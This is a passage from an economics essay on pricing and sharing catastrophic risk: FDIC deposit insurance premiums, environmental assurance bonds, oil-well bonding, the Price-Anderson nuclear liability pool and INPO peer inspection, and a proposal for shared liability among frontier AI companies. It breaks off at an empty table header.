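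Later writers disputed the conclusion but found little wrong with the reasoning. Craine (1995), in *Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance and Bank Charter Policy*, pointed out that people value insured accounts enough to accept lower interest on them, which gives banks a profit and makes fair pricing possible. In Craine's model, the insurer can't see what a bank holds, so it charges for the risk it expects the bank to take. The premium is fair and nobody receives a subsidy, but it wouldn't fall if the bank became more careful, so the bank has no incentive to do so. The bank therefore still takes too much risk, and the result is wasteful.

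Craine proposed separating insured deposits from private lending. Firms that hold only assets with public prices, such as government bonds, would issue the insured accounts, and an insurer could price the insurance by formula. Firms that make private loans would raise money from investors who knew they could lose it. Freixas and Rochet (1995), in *Fair pricing of deposit insurance*, agreed that fair pricing becomes possible once banks have a real economic reason to manage deposits, but argued that it is never desirable. An insurer that can't tell good banks from bad ones faces adverse selection, meaning that its terms are most attractive to the customers it least wants. The best premium schedule accepts some unfairness between banks to reduce the cost of adverse selection.

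Kupiec and O'Brien (1998), in *Deposit Insurance, Bank Incentives, and the Design of Regulatory Policy*, tested these schemes on four imaginary banks, each with three possible loans. If banks can raise capital from shareholders at no extra cost, the insurer can require them to back every insured deposit with safe bonds and charge nothing for the insurance. The banks will still make all their good loans, using shareholders' money. But raising capital does cost extra, so this rule stops some good loans. A fair premium does better and needs no capital rule, provided the insurer can value every loan and the bank can't change its assets once the insurer has set the premium. If banks can change their assets afterward, two of the four could gain by switching to riskier ones. Kupiec and O'Brien conclude that the insurer would need about as much information as an insider has to set the best terms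 for each bank.

The impossibility result is less alarming for actual banks, because they do make money on deposits. In practice, it implies that getting banks to report truthfully costs money, which either depositors or taxpayers will pay.

### What banks actually pay

The FDIC sets banks' rates from measures such as capital and the ratings its supervisors give after examining them, rather than relying on what banks say about themselves. For most of its history, though, it charged every bank the same rate. From 1935 to 1990 this was one-twelfth of one per cent of deposits, or about 8.3 basis points, and from 1950 the FDIC usually gave part of it back. On the figures above, 8.3 basis points is slightly more than the cautious bank's fair premium and about a ninth of the risky bank's.

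After the bank failures of the 1980s, Congress passed a law in 1991 requiring premiums to depend on risk. The FDIC introduced its first risk-based system in 1993 (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020, *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC*). The system sorted banks into nine classes, based on three capital groups and three supervisory rating groups. The FDIC has revised the rates several times since.

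| Period | Premium, in basis points | How much it varied with risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1935–1990 | 8.3, before rebates | Not at all |
| From 1993 | 23 to 31 | Nine classes, with similar rates |
| 1996–2006 | Zero for most banks | Over 90% of banks were in the safest class |
| From 2007 | 5 to 43 | Four classes, with most banks still in the safest |
| From 2009 | 7 to 77.5 | Also depended on how the bank borrowed |
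| From 2016 | 1.5 to 40 | As before, with lower rates |
| 2023 | 2.5 to 42 | As before |

(The later rates apply to a broader base than domestic deposits, so they are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones or with the fair premiums above.)

In the first risk-based system, the riskiest class paid about a third more than the safest. A bank with $10 billion of deposits that moved from the safest class to the riskiest would have paid an extra $8 million, while the guarantee in the example rose in value by $65.5 million. Galle's finding that a few rates can achieve most of what many rates would offers little reassurance here, because it assumes that firms are spread among the groups, and from 1996 nearly all banks were in one of the FDIC's nine classes.

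The decade of free insurance came from a rule about the FDIC's reserves. Congress had set a target for the fund of 1.25% of insured deposits, and in 1996 it barred the FDIC from charging the safest class of banks while the fund was above the target. Pennacchi objects that the size of the fund depends on past premiums and failures, whereas a fair premium depends on future failures. A target for the fund also makes insurance cheap in a boom and expensive in a slump. By the end of 2008 the fund had fallen to 0.40% of insured deposits, and in February 2009 the FDIC approved a one-off surcharge of 20 basis points. After the banks protested, the FDIC offered to halve the surcharge if Congress would let it borrow more from the Treasury. A 2005 law had replaced the fixed target with a range, but the size of the fund still affects premiums. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed lowering them because the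 fund was in good health (Sanneh, 2026, *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees*).

In *How Do Government Guarantees Affect Deposit Supply?*, a revision of the paper that set out the formula, Flanagan, Kim and colleagues (2026) give three further reasons why premiums fall short of market value. The risk classes are broad, the FDIC seldom changes the rates, and it bases them on average losses, without the extra charge that investors would demand for recession risk. They cite an estimate that the market price was as much as 64 basis points in 2002, when most banks paid between 0 and 3. That was during the years of free insurance, so the gap is probably smaller now, though they still find that premiums move far less than market measures of bank risk.

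Politics also limits how closely a public insurer can match premiums to risk. Pennacchi quotes the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who doubted that a government could get away with charging banks in Texas more than banks in Idaho. Private investors can ask a bank that complains of overcharging for evidence that it is safer than they think, but a government agency has to justify its premiums with fairly simple rules. Pennacchi suggests, among other things, having private investors cover the first portion of losses, for instance by making banks issue subordinated debt, bonds that a failed bank repays only after its depositors and other creditors.

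India kept a flat premium for much longer. Its deposit insurer charged every bank 12 paise per 100 rupees of deposits (12 basis points) until it moved to risk-based premiums on 1 April 2026. At that rate, the cautious bank in the example would have paid nearly twice what its guarantee was worth, and the risky bank would have paid a sixth of what its guarantee was worth.

### Banks that borrow more as they fail

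If the premium does not rise when a bank gets into trouble, insured deposits become cheap compared with the bank's other funding. Bond investors demand more interest and uninsured depositors leave, but insured depositors will stay for much the same interest rate. A troubled bank therefore has a reason to collect as many insured deposits as it can. Flanagan and colleagues looked for this pattern in the accounts of American banks from 1986 to 2023.

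When the amount a bank set aside for bad loans, the main measure of risk, rose by one standard deviation, its insured deposits were 0.5% higher in the next quarter and its uninsured deposits fell. The bank also paid 2.2 to 2.7 basis points more interest on its insured deposits. This suggests that banks were trying to attract insured deposits, because they could have paid less if nervous savers had been seeking out insured accounts.

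These effects are small, and a bank's risk could result from its deposits rather than cause them. The paper therefore fixed each bank's mix of loans when the bank first appeared in the data and calculated how many would have gone bad given how each type of loan performed nationally. Using only that part of the risk, it found that a one-standard-deviation increase in bad loans raised insured deposits by 4.7%.

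Among 568 banks that failed between the end of 2000 and the end of 2023, bad loans rose from almost nothing to about 10% of all loans over the banks' last four years. Insured deposits grew by about 35% over the same period, and total deposits by about 33%. One to two years before failing, these banks paid roughly 0.3 percentage points above the baseline on one-year deposits.

Flanagan and colleagues think the deposits are unlikely to have caused the failures, because supervisors were watching these banks closely and the bad loans dated from earlier. This is less convincing for the start of the period. By their own account, a risky loan typically takes two to four years to go bad, so money that a bank raised four years before it failed could have paid for some of the loans that made it fail. They also infer each bank's subsidy from its risk rather than measuring it directly. But a desperate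 bank might want insured deposits at any price because nobody else will lend to it. The study is good evidence that troubled banks rely on the guarantee, but weaker evidence that a fairer premium would stop them.

A bank close to failure may be unable to pay a fair premium. Suppose the risky bank's losses have left its assets only 1% above its $10 billion of deposits. Merton's formula then gives a premium of about 194 basis points, or $194 million a year, but the bank has only $100 million of capital left. The 1991 law that introduced risk-based premiums also required supervisors to make such banks raise capital quickly or close them.

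## The case for money lodged in advance against unknown harm

A deposit insurer can study hundreds of failed banks before it sets a premium. The maker of a new drug or chemical has no such record of past failures, and neither does an official who wants to tax the risk. Doctors prescribed the sedative thalidomide to pregnant women in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and thousands of their babies were born with malformed limbs.

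Perrings (1989), in *Environmental bonds and environmental research in innovative activities*, asked how to make firms look for such harms before they launch anything. They have little reason to look on their own, because no market puts a price on a harm that nobody has discovered. Perrings's answer was an assurance bond, a refundable deposit based on the worst plausible loss rather than the odds. (Catastrophe bonds, which investors buy and which pay insurers after a disaster, are a different instrument.)

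The idea resembles a bottle deposit. In the early 1970s the economists Edwin Mills and Robert Solow separately proposed charging for a material as though its user would dispose of it in the most harmful way possible, then refunding users who disposed of it properly. Perrings extended this to activities whose most harmful outcome can only be guessed.

### From deposit to refund

An environmental authority sets the bond, or a body that arbitrates between the authority and the firm does so. It starts by separating the parts of the activity that have a track record from the parts that don't. For the familiar parts it uses expected harm, E. For the unfamiliar parts it uses W, the worst loss it finds believable. In the simplest version, the bond is

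B = E + W

Perrings took the idea of believability from the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who thought that people facing the unknown consider how much an outcome would surprise them rather than how probable it is. Perrings suggests that the Chernobyl meltdown made a meltdown at similar plants much easier to believe in, though it may not have changed the probability of one.

The authority recalculates the bond each period as evidence comes in. In Perrings's version, it keeps the interest and spends it on public research, so the activities that cause the most concern also raise the most money for studying them. *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (Costanza and Perrings, 1990) instead proposes holding the bond in an interest-bearing escrow account and returning it to the firm with part of the interest if the firm can prove that the suspected damage has not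 happened or will not happen. If damage occurs, the bond pays for repairs and compensates the victims. The firm also pays separately for any damage already known.

A firm can reduce its bond through research. If lodging money costs the firm 1% a year, and its research persuades the authority that the worst loss is $2 billion rather than $10 billion, the firm saves $80 million a year. A profit-maximising firm will keep spending on research until the last dollar saves only a dollar in bond costs. Perrings compares a firm that has not yet launched its activity to a job seeker who turns down offers until a good enough one arrives. If the bond would cost more than the activity earns, the firm continues its research or gives up, so the authority can use the bond to delay a launch.

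The bond also shifts the burden of proof. In court, victims usually have to show that a product hurt them, and a regulator often has to show that a product is dangerous before restricting it. Under a bond, the firm pays for as long as the doubt lasts, so it has to produce the evidence.

That evidence may be biased. Perrings admits that research paid for by the firm would tend to play down the harm, and doing so could greatly reduce the firm's bond under the formula. Suppose nobody knows the odds of a disaster at the $10 billion plant. The disaster then counts as an unfamiliar loss, and the bond is $10 billion. If the owner's engineers convince the authority that the odds are 1 in 1,000 a year, the disaster becomes a familiar risk and adds only its yearly expected harm of $10 million to the bond, plus whatever extra weight the authority gives to risk. The bond might then cover only about a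 thousandth of the harm from a disaster.

Costanza and Perrings avoid this problem by setting the bond at the largest potential damage and requiring proof that the damage won't occur, not just that it is unlikely. But the operator of a plant like this one may never be able to prove that. Animal tests can show within a few years that a new chemical is toxic, whereas thirty years without an explosion are weak evidence about a disaster expected once in 1,000 years. The case for a refundable bond is therefore stronger for new substances than for rare accidents.

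### Kysar's middle course

Kysar (2010), in *Ecologic*, proposed assurance bonds for nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre. Albert Lin, another law professor, had suggested this three years earlier. The benefits and dangers of the new materials were not well understood, which made the two main approaches to regulating risk hard to apply. Cost-benefit analysis requires estimates of both the benefits and the dangers, while the precautionary principle, which favors caution when the science is uncertain, could block something very useful.

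Kysar thinks supporters of cost-benefit analysis are inconsistent, because they doubt that officials can plan an economy but expect them to predict what a new substance will do to a river. He thinks supporters of precaution recognize how little anyone understands about the river but underestimate how badly regulation can go wrong. Kysar calls avoiding both mistakes "symmetric humility". A bond lets firms go ahead, makes them financially responsible for the harm they might cause, and gives each of them a reason to find out what that harm could be.

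The bond is attractive, but whether it is a middle course depends on its size. A small bond leaves most of the danger with the public, and one large enough to cover the worst case may in effect ban any firm that can't afford it.

### The cost of tied-up money

The $10 billion plant earns $30 million a year before it pays for precautions or risk. Even if escrow pays interest, the owner will probably earn less on the money than it costs to raise. If the difference is 1% a year, a $10 billion bond costs $100 million a year, and the plant closes even though it is worth $23 million a year to society with the precaution in place.

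The bond does give the owner the right reason to be careful. With the full $10 billion at stake, the $2 million precaution saves $5 million a year in expected losses, so an owner who could afford the bond would take the precaution. But the cost of carrying the bond does not depend on the danger. The authority never states a probability, so the owner's financing rate acts as one. At 1% a year on the worst loss, the owner pays $100 million a year, the same as under a risk tax if the disaster struck once a century on average. The owner would still pay $100 million if the true odds were one in a million.

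A smaller bond doesn't solve the problem either. The largest bond this plant could carry and still break even is about $2.7 billion. Together with the firm's other assets of $500 million, that puts $3.2 billion at stake, short of the $4 billion needed to make the precaution worthwhile under strict liability.

The firm could lodge a bank guarantee instead of cash, but the bank would want to know how likely it was to have to pay, so someone would still have to estimate the odds of harm. The bank would also want collateral, and a firm with $500 million couldn't provide enough for a $10 billion guarantee.

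Perrings might accept the closure, at least for a time, since the bond is supposed to hold back a worrying activity until somebody has studied it. That is reasonable if a few years of study could settle the matter, but much less so if they couldn't, because the delay then has no natural end. A firm also has less to gain from research when it can't open at all. A firm already carrying the $10 billion bond saves $80 million a year by proving that the worst loss is $2 billion. The owner of the closed plant gains only what it could earn after reopening, about $8 million a year after paying $20 million to carry the smaller bond and allowing $2 million for the risk of losing it.

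### Proof of means instead of a deposit

Other financial responsibility requirements are milder, because a firm can meet them with insurance or with assets it keeps using. In a 2005 article, Shavell analysed two such requirements, minimum assets and compulsory insurance. In the model, people differ in wealth and in how much they gain from a dangerous activity. The state can observe their wealth, but not their gains or how careful they are.

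A minimum asset rule keeps out the poorest people, who have the least to lose and would take the least care. It also keeps out some people who would gain more than the harm they could be expected to cause. A minimum is worthwhile only if the average gain is smaller than the expected harm from someone who takes no care. Even then, the best minimum is lower than the full harm, because someone whose assets fall just short of it behaves almost perfectly. Excluding that person prevents almost no harm and may lose a useful participant.

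Compulsory insurance can be more selective than an asset minimum. In one of Shavell's examples, an activity has a one-in-ten chance of causing $100 of harm, however careful people are. Two-thirds of people would gain $5 from it and one-third would gain $15. Since the expected harm is $10, only the second group should take part. A $50 asset minimum keeps out everyone who would gain $5, but it also keeps out people who would gain $15 and have less than $50 in assets. Full insurance costs $10, so only people who would gain $15 buy it, and they need only $10 to take part.

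Insurance also affects how much care people take, and the effect depends on whether the insurer can observe that care. Shavell considers a person with $100,000 in assets who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. If the person is uninsured, cutting that chance by a tenth of a percentage point saves them $100 in expected liability. If the law requires them to buy $500,000 of cover and the insurer can check how careful they are, the same effort lowers their premium by $500. When insurers can check care in this way, the best insurance requirement always does better than the best minimum asset requirement.

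Insurance makes people less careful if the insurer can't check how much care they take. Part of the reason is ordinary moral hazard, but paying the premium also leaves people with less to lose, even if a claim would bankrupt them despite their insurance. Someone with $200,000 who pays $30,000 for insurance has only $170,000 left to protect. Requiring a minimum level of assets doesn't make the people who meet it less careful, so it may be a better rule than requiring insurance.

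Shavell's worry about excluding useful people applies less to companies. A driver may value a trip highly but lack the money for a premium, whereas a company can borrow against its expected profits. Shavell concludes that full compulsory insurance is desirable for firms if insurers can observe their care and the potential victims are strangers. If the victims are the firm's customers, they can consider a known danger when deciding what to buy, and such requirements tend to do more harm than good.

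The table applies these rules to the plant, again assuming odds of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 2,000 with the precaution. The insurance rule requires cover and assets totaling $10 billion, and premiums are assumed to be fair.

| Rule | Yearly cost to the owner with $500 million | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion bond | $107 million with the precaution | Plant closes |
| Insurance, and the insurer checks the equipment | $7 million, including the precaution | Plant opens with the precaution |
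| Insurance, and the insurer can't check | $10 million | Plant opens without the precaution |
| Minimum assets of $4 billion | None, because the rule excludes this owner | Plant needs a richer owner |

Insurance does best here even when the insurer can't check whether the owner took the precaution, because this owner would have skipped it anyway and the premium at least covers the expected harm. But any insurer would need to estimate the odds of an accident, which the bond was supposed to make unnecessary. The asset minimum needs no insurer and doesn't force the richer owner to set money aside, though the owner might lose or move the assets before an accident.

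### How American rules work

*Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations* (Boyd, 2001) reviews the American rules, which cover landfills, oil and gas wells, mines, nuclear plants, underground fuel tanks, and ships carrying oil or hazardous cargo. A firm can buy insurance, get a letter of credit from a bank, put money into a trust fund, or buy a surety bond, in which a specialist company promises to pay if the firm does not. Most programs let a wealthy firm rely on its own assets and credit rating, and some accept a guarantee from its parent company.

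Boyd defends the rules, partly because they give outsiders a reason to monitor polluters. An insurer or bank that might have to pay for a leaking tank will want to know how old the tank is. Without such rules, a polluter can avoid paying by going bankrupt or dissolving, and an environmental claim against a bankrupt firm generally has no priority over its other debts. The United States had an estimated 190,000 abandoned underground petroleum tanks, and a federal fund for cleaning up oil spills had recovered only 19% of its spending from those responsible. Of 40 medium-sized waste disposal firms in one government study, 37 had estimated obligations larger than their net worth.

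These figures show why regulators want security, but not how much worse things would have been without the rules. Boyd also found that some rules required too little money, and some accepted forms of proof that left the public exposed. Relying on a firm's own balance sheet is risky because a firm that is rich when it applies for the permit may be bankrupt by the time the bill arrives.

### How much drillers have to lodge

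Oil and gas wells are well suited to bonding because every well eventually needs plugging, and states have plugged enough abandoned ones, thousands in all, to know roughly what it costs. But when Ho and Munnings, in *Managing Environmental Liability*, compared required bonds with the cost of plugging abandoned wells in 13 states, the bonds fell short of the average cost in 11. They recommend varying the bond with factors that affect the cost, such as a well's depth and location. A study of Texas drillers found that bonding did change their conduct, but if the bond is much smaller than the plugging cost, a failing operator is still better off abandoning the well than plugging it.

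Federal bonds fell even further behind. In 1951 the government set the minimum bond for all of an operator's wells on federal land in one state at $25,000, and in 1960 it set the minimum for a single lease at $10,000. Both stayed there for more than sixty years. In 2023 bonds averaged about $3,900 per well, while clean-up costs averaged $71,000, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers* (2026), a campaign group's fact sheet. The Bureau of Land Management's *Fluid Mineral Leases and Leasing Process* (2024), a rule from the Interior Department agency that leases federal land to drillers, raised the minimums to $500,000 for a state and $150,000 for a lease.

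In June 2026, the Bureau of Land Management's *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026) proposed returning to bonds of $25,000 and $10,000. The bureau argues that large bonds tie up capital and discourage drilling, contrary to President Trump's orders to expand energy production. At the 1% carrying cost used for the plant, the 2024 increase in the statewide bond would cost an operator only $4,750 a year. But the bureau says small operators with weak credit face high premiums and large collateral demands, so they could pay far more.

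The complaint is partly right. On the campaign group's figures, the typical lease bond covers a single well, so the $150,000 minimum is about twice the average clean-up cost. But the average statewide bond covers about 66 wells, which would cost $4.7 million to clean up, about nine times the $500,000 minimum. A flat minimum is therefore too high for some small operators and far too low for large ones. It also does nothing to discourage an operator from drilling another well, because the required minimum stays the same. A charge per well, adjusted for depth, would solve most of these problems.

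The Bureau of Land Management acknowledges that lower minimums could weaken operators' incentive to clean up. It plans to rely on reviewing every bond at least once every five years and demanding more from risky operators. It could already demand more under the old minimums, but government auditors found that 82% of bonds were at the minimum, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The bureau has since tightened its reviews and now requires full cover from operators with more than half their wells idle, so the old record may be too pessimistic a guide. The group's estimate that taxpayers could face $6.2 billion in costs is too high as a forecast because it assumes that every operator abandons its wells.

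Public comments on the proposal closed on 24 August 2026, and no final rule had appeared by early December. The Bureau of Land Management's *Extension of phase-in deadline for federal onshore oil and gas statewide bonds* gave operators with existing statewide bonds until June 2027, a year longer than before, to raise them to $500,000. The bureau may therefore abolish the higher minimum before many operators have had to meet it.

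## The case for billing the whole industry after one member's catastrophe

A $10 billion bond would close the plant in the example, because the owner would pay every year to tie up money that victims will probably never need. Under a retrospective assessment, every firm in an industry accepts a duty in advance to share the bill if one of them causes a disaster, but nobody sets aside or pays any money until that happens.

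Suppose 100 companies each own one such plant, with $500 million of assets and a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing $10 billion of harm. When one plant explodes, its owner pays all $500 million it has. The other 99 companies split the remaining $9.5 billion, about $96 million each. They can all afford it, so the victims get the full amount, and no official has had to estimate the odds.

The prospect of these bills affects the decision to run a plant much as a risk tax would. Each company can expect to pay about $9.5 million a year toward the others' disasters, since each of the 99 other plants has a 1-in-1,000 chance of costing it $96 million. It also expects to lose $500,000 a year through its own. The total is $10 million, which is the expected harm from one plant, so a plant that earns less than that loses money for its owner. (As with ordinary liability, this depends on the owner believing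 in the risk.)

Sharing the bill does less to encourage the $2 million precaution. A company that takes it still saves only $250,000 a year, and the other $4.75 million of the benefit goes to its 99 rivals. But the rivals now have a reason to insist on it. If all 100 companies take the precaution, each spends $2 million and cuts its expected bills from $10 million to $5 million. Much of the case for shared liability depends on this pressure from rivals, because they probably understand the technology better than any official does.

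Billing the whole industry works only if the group is rich enough. Five such companies could raise at most $2.5 billion between them, so the precaution at one plant would save the group only $1.25 million a year, less than the precaution costs. They would need $4 billion between them, as much as a single owner would need. Someone also has to monitor each company. With 100 members, each rival gains just $48,000 a year from one company's precaution, which wouldn't pay for an inspector, so they would have to hire inspectors together.

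### How the American nuclear scheme works

American nuclear operators have had a duty to help pay for one another's accidents since 1975. Before then, under the original Price-Anderson Act of 1957, private insurers covered the first $60 million of harm to the public from a reactor accident and the government promised another $500 million. Congress wanted to guarantee some money for victims and to reassure companies that fear of enormous claims would otherwise have kept out of nuclear power.

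In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's promise with one from the industry. The government's share shrank as the number of reactors grew, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors. When the 80th large reactor got its licence in November 1982, private insurance and the industry's promise together passed the old $560 million total, which effectively ended federal indemnity for large reactors.

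The table shows the layers as they stand in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, which dates from July 2025.

| Layer | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $500 million per site | Insurers, for a premium averaging about $1.5 million a year per site |
| Retrospective assessment | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion from 95 reactors | The owners of all the reactors |
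| Surcharge of 5% | About $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million in all | The same owners |
| Anything beyond that | Whatever Congress decides | The law names no source |

The first three layers total about $16.3 billion, which is also the most the industry can owe for one accident. Critics call this limit a subsidy to nuclear power, though the size of the subsidy depends on disputed estimates of the odds of an accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) adds that no owner owes more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year. The whole industry therefore pays at most about $2.3 billion a year.

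A $10 billion nuclear accident would use up the $500 million of insurance and leave $9.5 billion to divide among 95 reactors, or $100 million each. At $24.7 million a year per reactor, the owners would take just over four years to pay. Victims could wait that long for some of their money, and once payments passed 15% of the funds, a federal court would have to approve a plan for who would be paid first.

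The money might not cover the worst accidents. Arceneaux and colleagues collected reactor owners' estimates of the economic damage beyond the plant in the most extreme accident the owners considered. These ranged from $6 billion to almost $57 billion, so the $16.3 billion would cover the lowest estimate but less than a third of the highest. Congress has committed to considering further relief if the damage exceeds the available money, but it hasn't promised an amount.

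No accident has yet reached the industry's layer. The largest claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, and private insurance covered all of them, about $71 million including legal costs. The insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and asked for any unspent money back, and the families returned several thousand dollars. This tested the insurance layer, but nobody has tested whether the owners of 95 reactors would pay a $15 billion bill.

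### The same bill for every reactor

The assessment does not depend on how safely a company runs its reactor. Every reactor of at least 100 megawatts owes the same amount, and the 95 reactors in the pool include San Onofre Unit 1 in California, which no longer operates. But a plant made up of several small reactors can count as one reactor. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of six 120-megawatt units, which together would owe at most $165.9 million with the surcharge, compared with nearly $1 billion for six large reactors. Reactors below 100 megawatts owe nothing to the pool.

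The company that causes the accident pays only an equal share. If the $10 billion plant were a reactor in this scheme, its owner would owe $100 million after a disaster, compared with all $500 million under ordinary liability. Halving the odds of a disaster would save the owner $50,000 a year in assessments, a fifth of the already small $250,000 it would otherwise save. The owner would also lose the reactor, which is a much stronger reason for care. The clean-up at Three Mile Island cost about $973 million and took 12 years, and the NRC now requires owners to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for damage on site.

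A company that owns 20 of the 95 reactors would pay about a fifth of any large bill, wherever the accident happened, so a precaution at all its plants would save it much more than the same precaution would save the owner of one reactor. For owners with few reactors, any useful incentive from the assessment has to come from the other companies.

### How nuclear companies police each other

Nuclear companies watch each other closely. In December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* gave the first in-depth account of INPO. The title echoes a remark by Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, who told other utility chiefs that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee."

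*A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) draws on Rees to explain how INPO gets companies to comply without any legal power to close a plant. Once a year, in what one executive called "management by embarrassment," INPO's president showed the assembled chief executives every company's grade. The best performers received praise and a plaque, while those at the bottom had to discuss their problems in front of their peers.

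Embarrassment wasn't always enough to make a company improve. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO found managers who would not enforce standards, and a year later it again found serious problems. Its president wrote a stern letter and met the company's executives privately, but the results of the next inspection were still bad. INPO then formed a panel from the rest of the industry, which criticised the senior managers so harshly that the company's board pushed them into early retirement. Their successors made the changes INPO had asked for.

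The grading worked partly because outsiders couldn't see it. INPO at first sent its reports on each plant to the whole industry, and Rees noticed that they were tactful. The inspectors held back because chief executives worried about what frank written criticism could do to them. INPO later sent each report only to the plant's owner, and INPO's chief executive said discussions became more candid. But the public can't check the inspectors' work, and INPO's board consists of executives from the companies it inspects.

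INPO still works in much the same way. In its part of the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, published in May 2026, INPO says it scores each plant from 1 to 5 and reports the result to the company's chief executive. It also sorts plants into three levels of monitoring, partly by the risk each poses to the rest of the industry. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, the industry's jointly owned insurer takes the scores into account when it sets a reactor's premium. So a careful owner does get a financial reward, but through insurance rather than the retrospective assessment.

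Plants have become more reliable since INPO began. Taylor and Wolak report that the risk of an unplanned shutdown fell faster after Three Mile Island than before, and fell most at the plants where it had been highest. That is what one would expect if the industry were getting its worst members to improve. But the NRC also changed its oversight after 1979, better operators took over many plants, and new pricing rules rewarded owners for keeping reactors running. Taylor and Wolak say INPO played a major part in the improvement, but they don't separate its effect from those of the other changes.

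It is even less clear that the shared bill produced INPO. Devanney, in *Why is INPO far more effective*, argues that it did, because Three Mile Island showed the companies that Price-Anderson had made them each other's insurers. Taylor and Wolak instead stress the fear that another accident would close every reactor in the country, since utilities had other ways to make electricity.

The dates and amounts support Taylor and Wolak. Companies had been required to share the bill since 1975, but they created nothing like INPO until an accident had frightened the public. An owner could then owe at most about $5 million per reactor, a tiny amount compared with the cost of losing the reactor. The maximum is now $158 million, so it may matter more today, but INPO is weak evidence that shared liability alone makes companies police each other.

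### Shared bills in banking and insurance

Banks also pay for each other's failures. When Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank collapsed in March 2023, the government protected all their deposits, including those above the insured limit. The law required the FDIC to recover the cost of that extra protection from other banks through a special assessment.

The FDIC charged each bank on the uninsured deposits it held at the end of 2022, excluding the first $5 billion. The rate was 13.4 basis points a year for eight quarters, so a bank with $105 billion of uninsured deposits owed $134 million a year. The FDIC expected about 114 banking organisations to pay, and small banks owed nothing. In its final rule, in November 2023, the FDIC estimated the total cost at $16.3 billion. It raised the estimate to more than $20 billion in early 2024 and had lowered it to less than $17 billion by late 2025.

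Charging this way made some sense because banks with many uninsured depositors had the most to fear from a spreading panic. But the FDIC chose the formula after the failures and applied it to deposits held before them, so no bank could have become safer in response. At most, the assessment might influence banks that expect to be charged the same way next time.

State guaranty funds do a similar job when an insurance company fails. They pay its customers' claims up to a limit and generally bill the surviving insurers in proportion to the premiums they collect in that state, commonly up to 1% or 2% of premiums a year. Many states then let insurers recover the money through higher prices or lower taxes, which eases the burden on them but also gives them less reason to care whether a competitor is reckless.

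Banks and insurers have shared the cost of failures for decades, but neither industry has built anything as intrusive as INPO. Government supervisors already examine them, and there are so many firms that each pays only a small part of the cost of a typical failure. Taylor and Wolak add that people regard finance as essential, so a bank has little reason to fear that one rival's collapse will put the whole industry out of business.

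### Careful firms pay for careless ones

An equal bill is unfair to safe companies and can drive them out of business while more dangerous ones survive. Suppose one of the 100 plants has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster while the others remain at 1 in 1,000. It imposes $1 million a year of expected harm, but its owner expects to pay about $9.5 million toward the others' disasters. If the plant earns $8 million, it will close, while a plant ten times as dangerous that earns $11 million will stay open.

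The industry could instead give riskier companies a larger share of the bill. If one company took the precaution and halved its risk, it would owe about half as much whenever another plant exploded. That would save it roughly $4.7 million a year, on top of the $250,000 it saves on its own liability, so it would take the $2 million precaution without any pressure from rivals.

This version needs much less information than a risk tax. An official has to know that the precaution halves the risk, but not whether the risk starts at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The company's own view of the odds determines how much it expects to save. Somebody would still have to check the equipment at each plant, and the companies would argue about whose was safer, but comparing two plants is usually easier than estimating how often either will explode.

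### A bill that arrives at the worst time

A disaster can also damage the companies that have to pay for it. The FDIC faced this problem in 2009, when banks protested against its surcharge during a financial crisis. After the 2023 bank failures, it waited until the following year to start collecting and spread the charge over two years, because it had a fund to draw on in the meantime. An industry without such a fund has to borrow or make the victims wait.

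Arceneaux and colleagues used ordinary financial accounts to assess what nuclear companies could afford. They concluded that owners could pay between $20 million and $50 million a year per reactor, and that above $50 million small companies and those with several reactors might be unable to pay. The yearly cap of $24.7 million is within that range.

An accident like the one at Fukushima in 2011 would be harder for the industry to pay for. Three reactors at one site released radiation, and the harm to the public has exceeded $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service treats a similar American disaster as three accidents under the liability limit, which would raise the industry's total to $47.8 billion. The yearly cap applies to each accident, so owners could owe about $74 million a year per reactor, well above the amount Arceneaux and colleagues thought every owner could afford. If the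 government shut down other reactors as a precaution, their owners would also lose the income they needed to pay.

The group can also shrink before an accident happens. The United States had 110 operating reactors in 1996 and 94 in 2020, and at today's rates each departure removes up to $158 million from the pool. A company might also keep its plant in a subsidiary with few other assets, which could then pay very little of what it had promised. A retrospective assessment therefore needs some of the same checks as a bond, because an official has to make sure in advance that members could pay.

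### Sharing the bill among AI companies

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes such a scheme for the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. If one of them caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the harm, the others would have to cover the rest. Friedman hopes this liability would lead them to inspect each other, share safety tools and agree on common standards, with an exemption from competition law if necessary.

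In its simplest form, the scheme is tougher on the company at fault than Price-Anderson. Friedman would make that company exhaust its own resources before the others paid anything, as happens when an insurer fails. The company would lose everything with or without the scheme, so sharing the rest of the bill wouldn't weaken its reasons for care. But Friedman also considers asking the others to pay sooner, in case the failing company was close to an important safety discovery or a less scrupulous company might buy its technology. That would bring back some moral hazard, which Friedman suggests limiting by treating the others' payments as loans the company at fault must repay.

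Friedman also wants riskier companies to pay a larger share, which could give each company its own reason to be careful. But the suggested formula uses computing power, model size and AI revenue, which mostly measure how big a company is. A company that spent heavily on safety without shrinking would owe as much as before, the same flaw that Trout found in the old nuclear fee. To reward safety, the formula would have to include something like INPO's scores, and nobody yet has a comparable record of inspecting AI companies.

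| Scheme | What determines each member's share | Does taking more care reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
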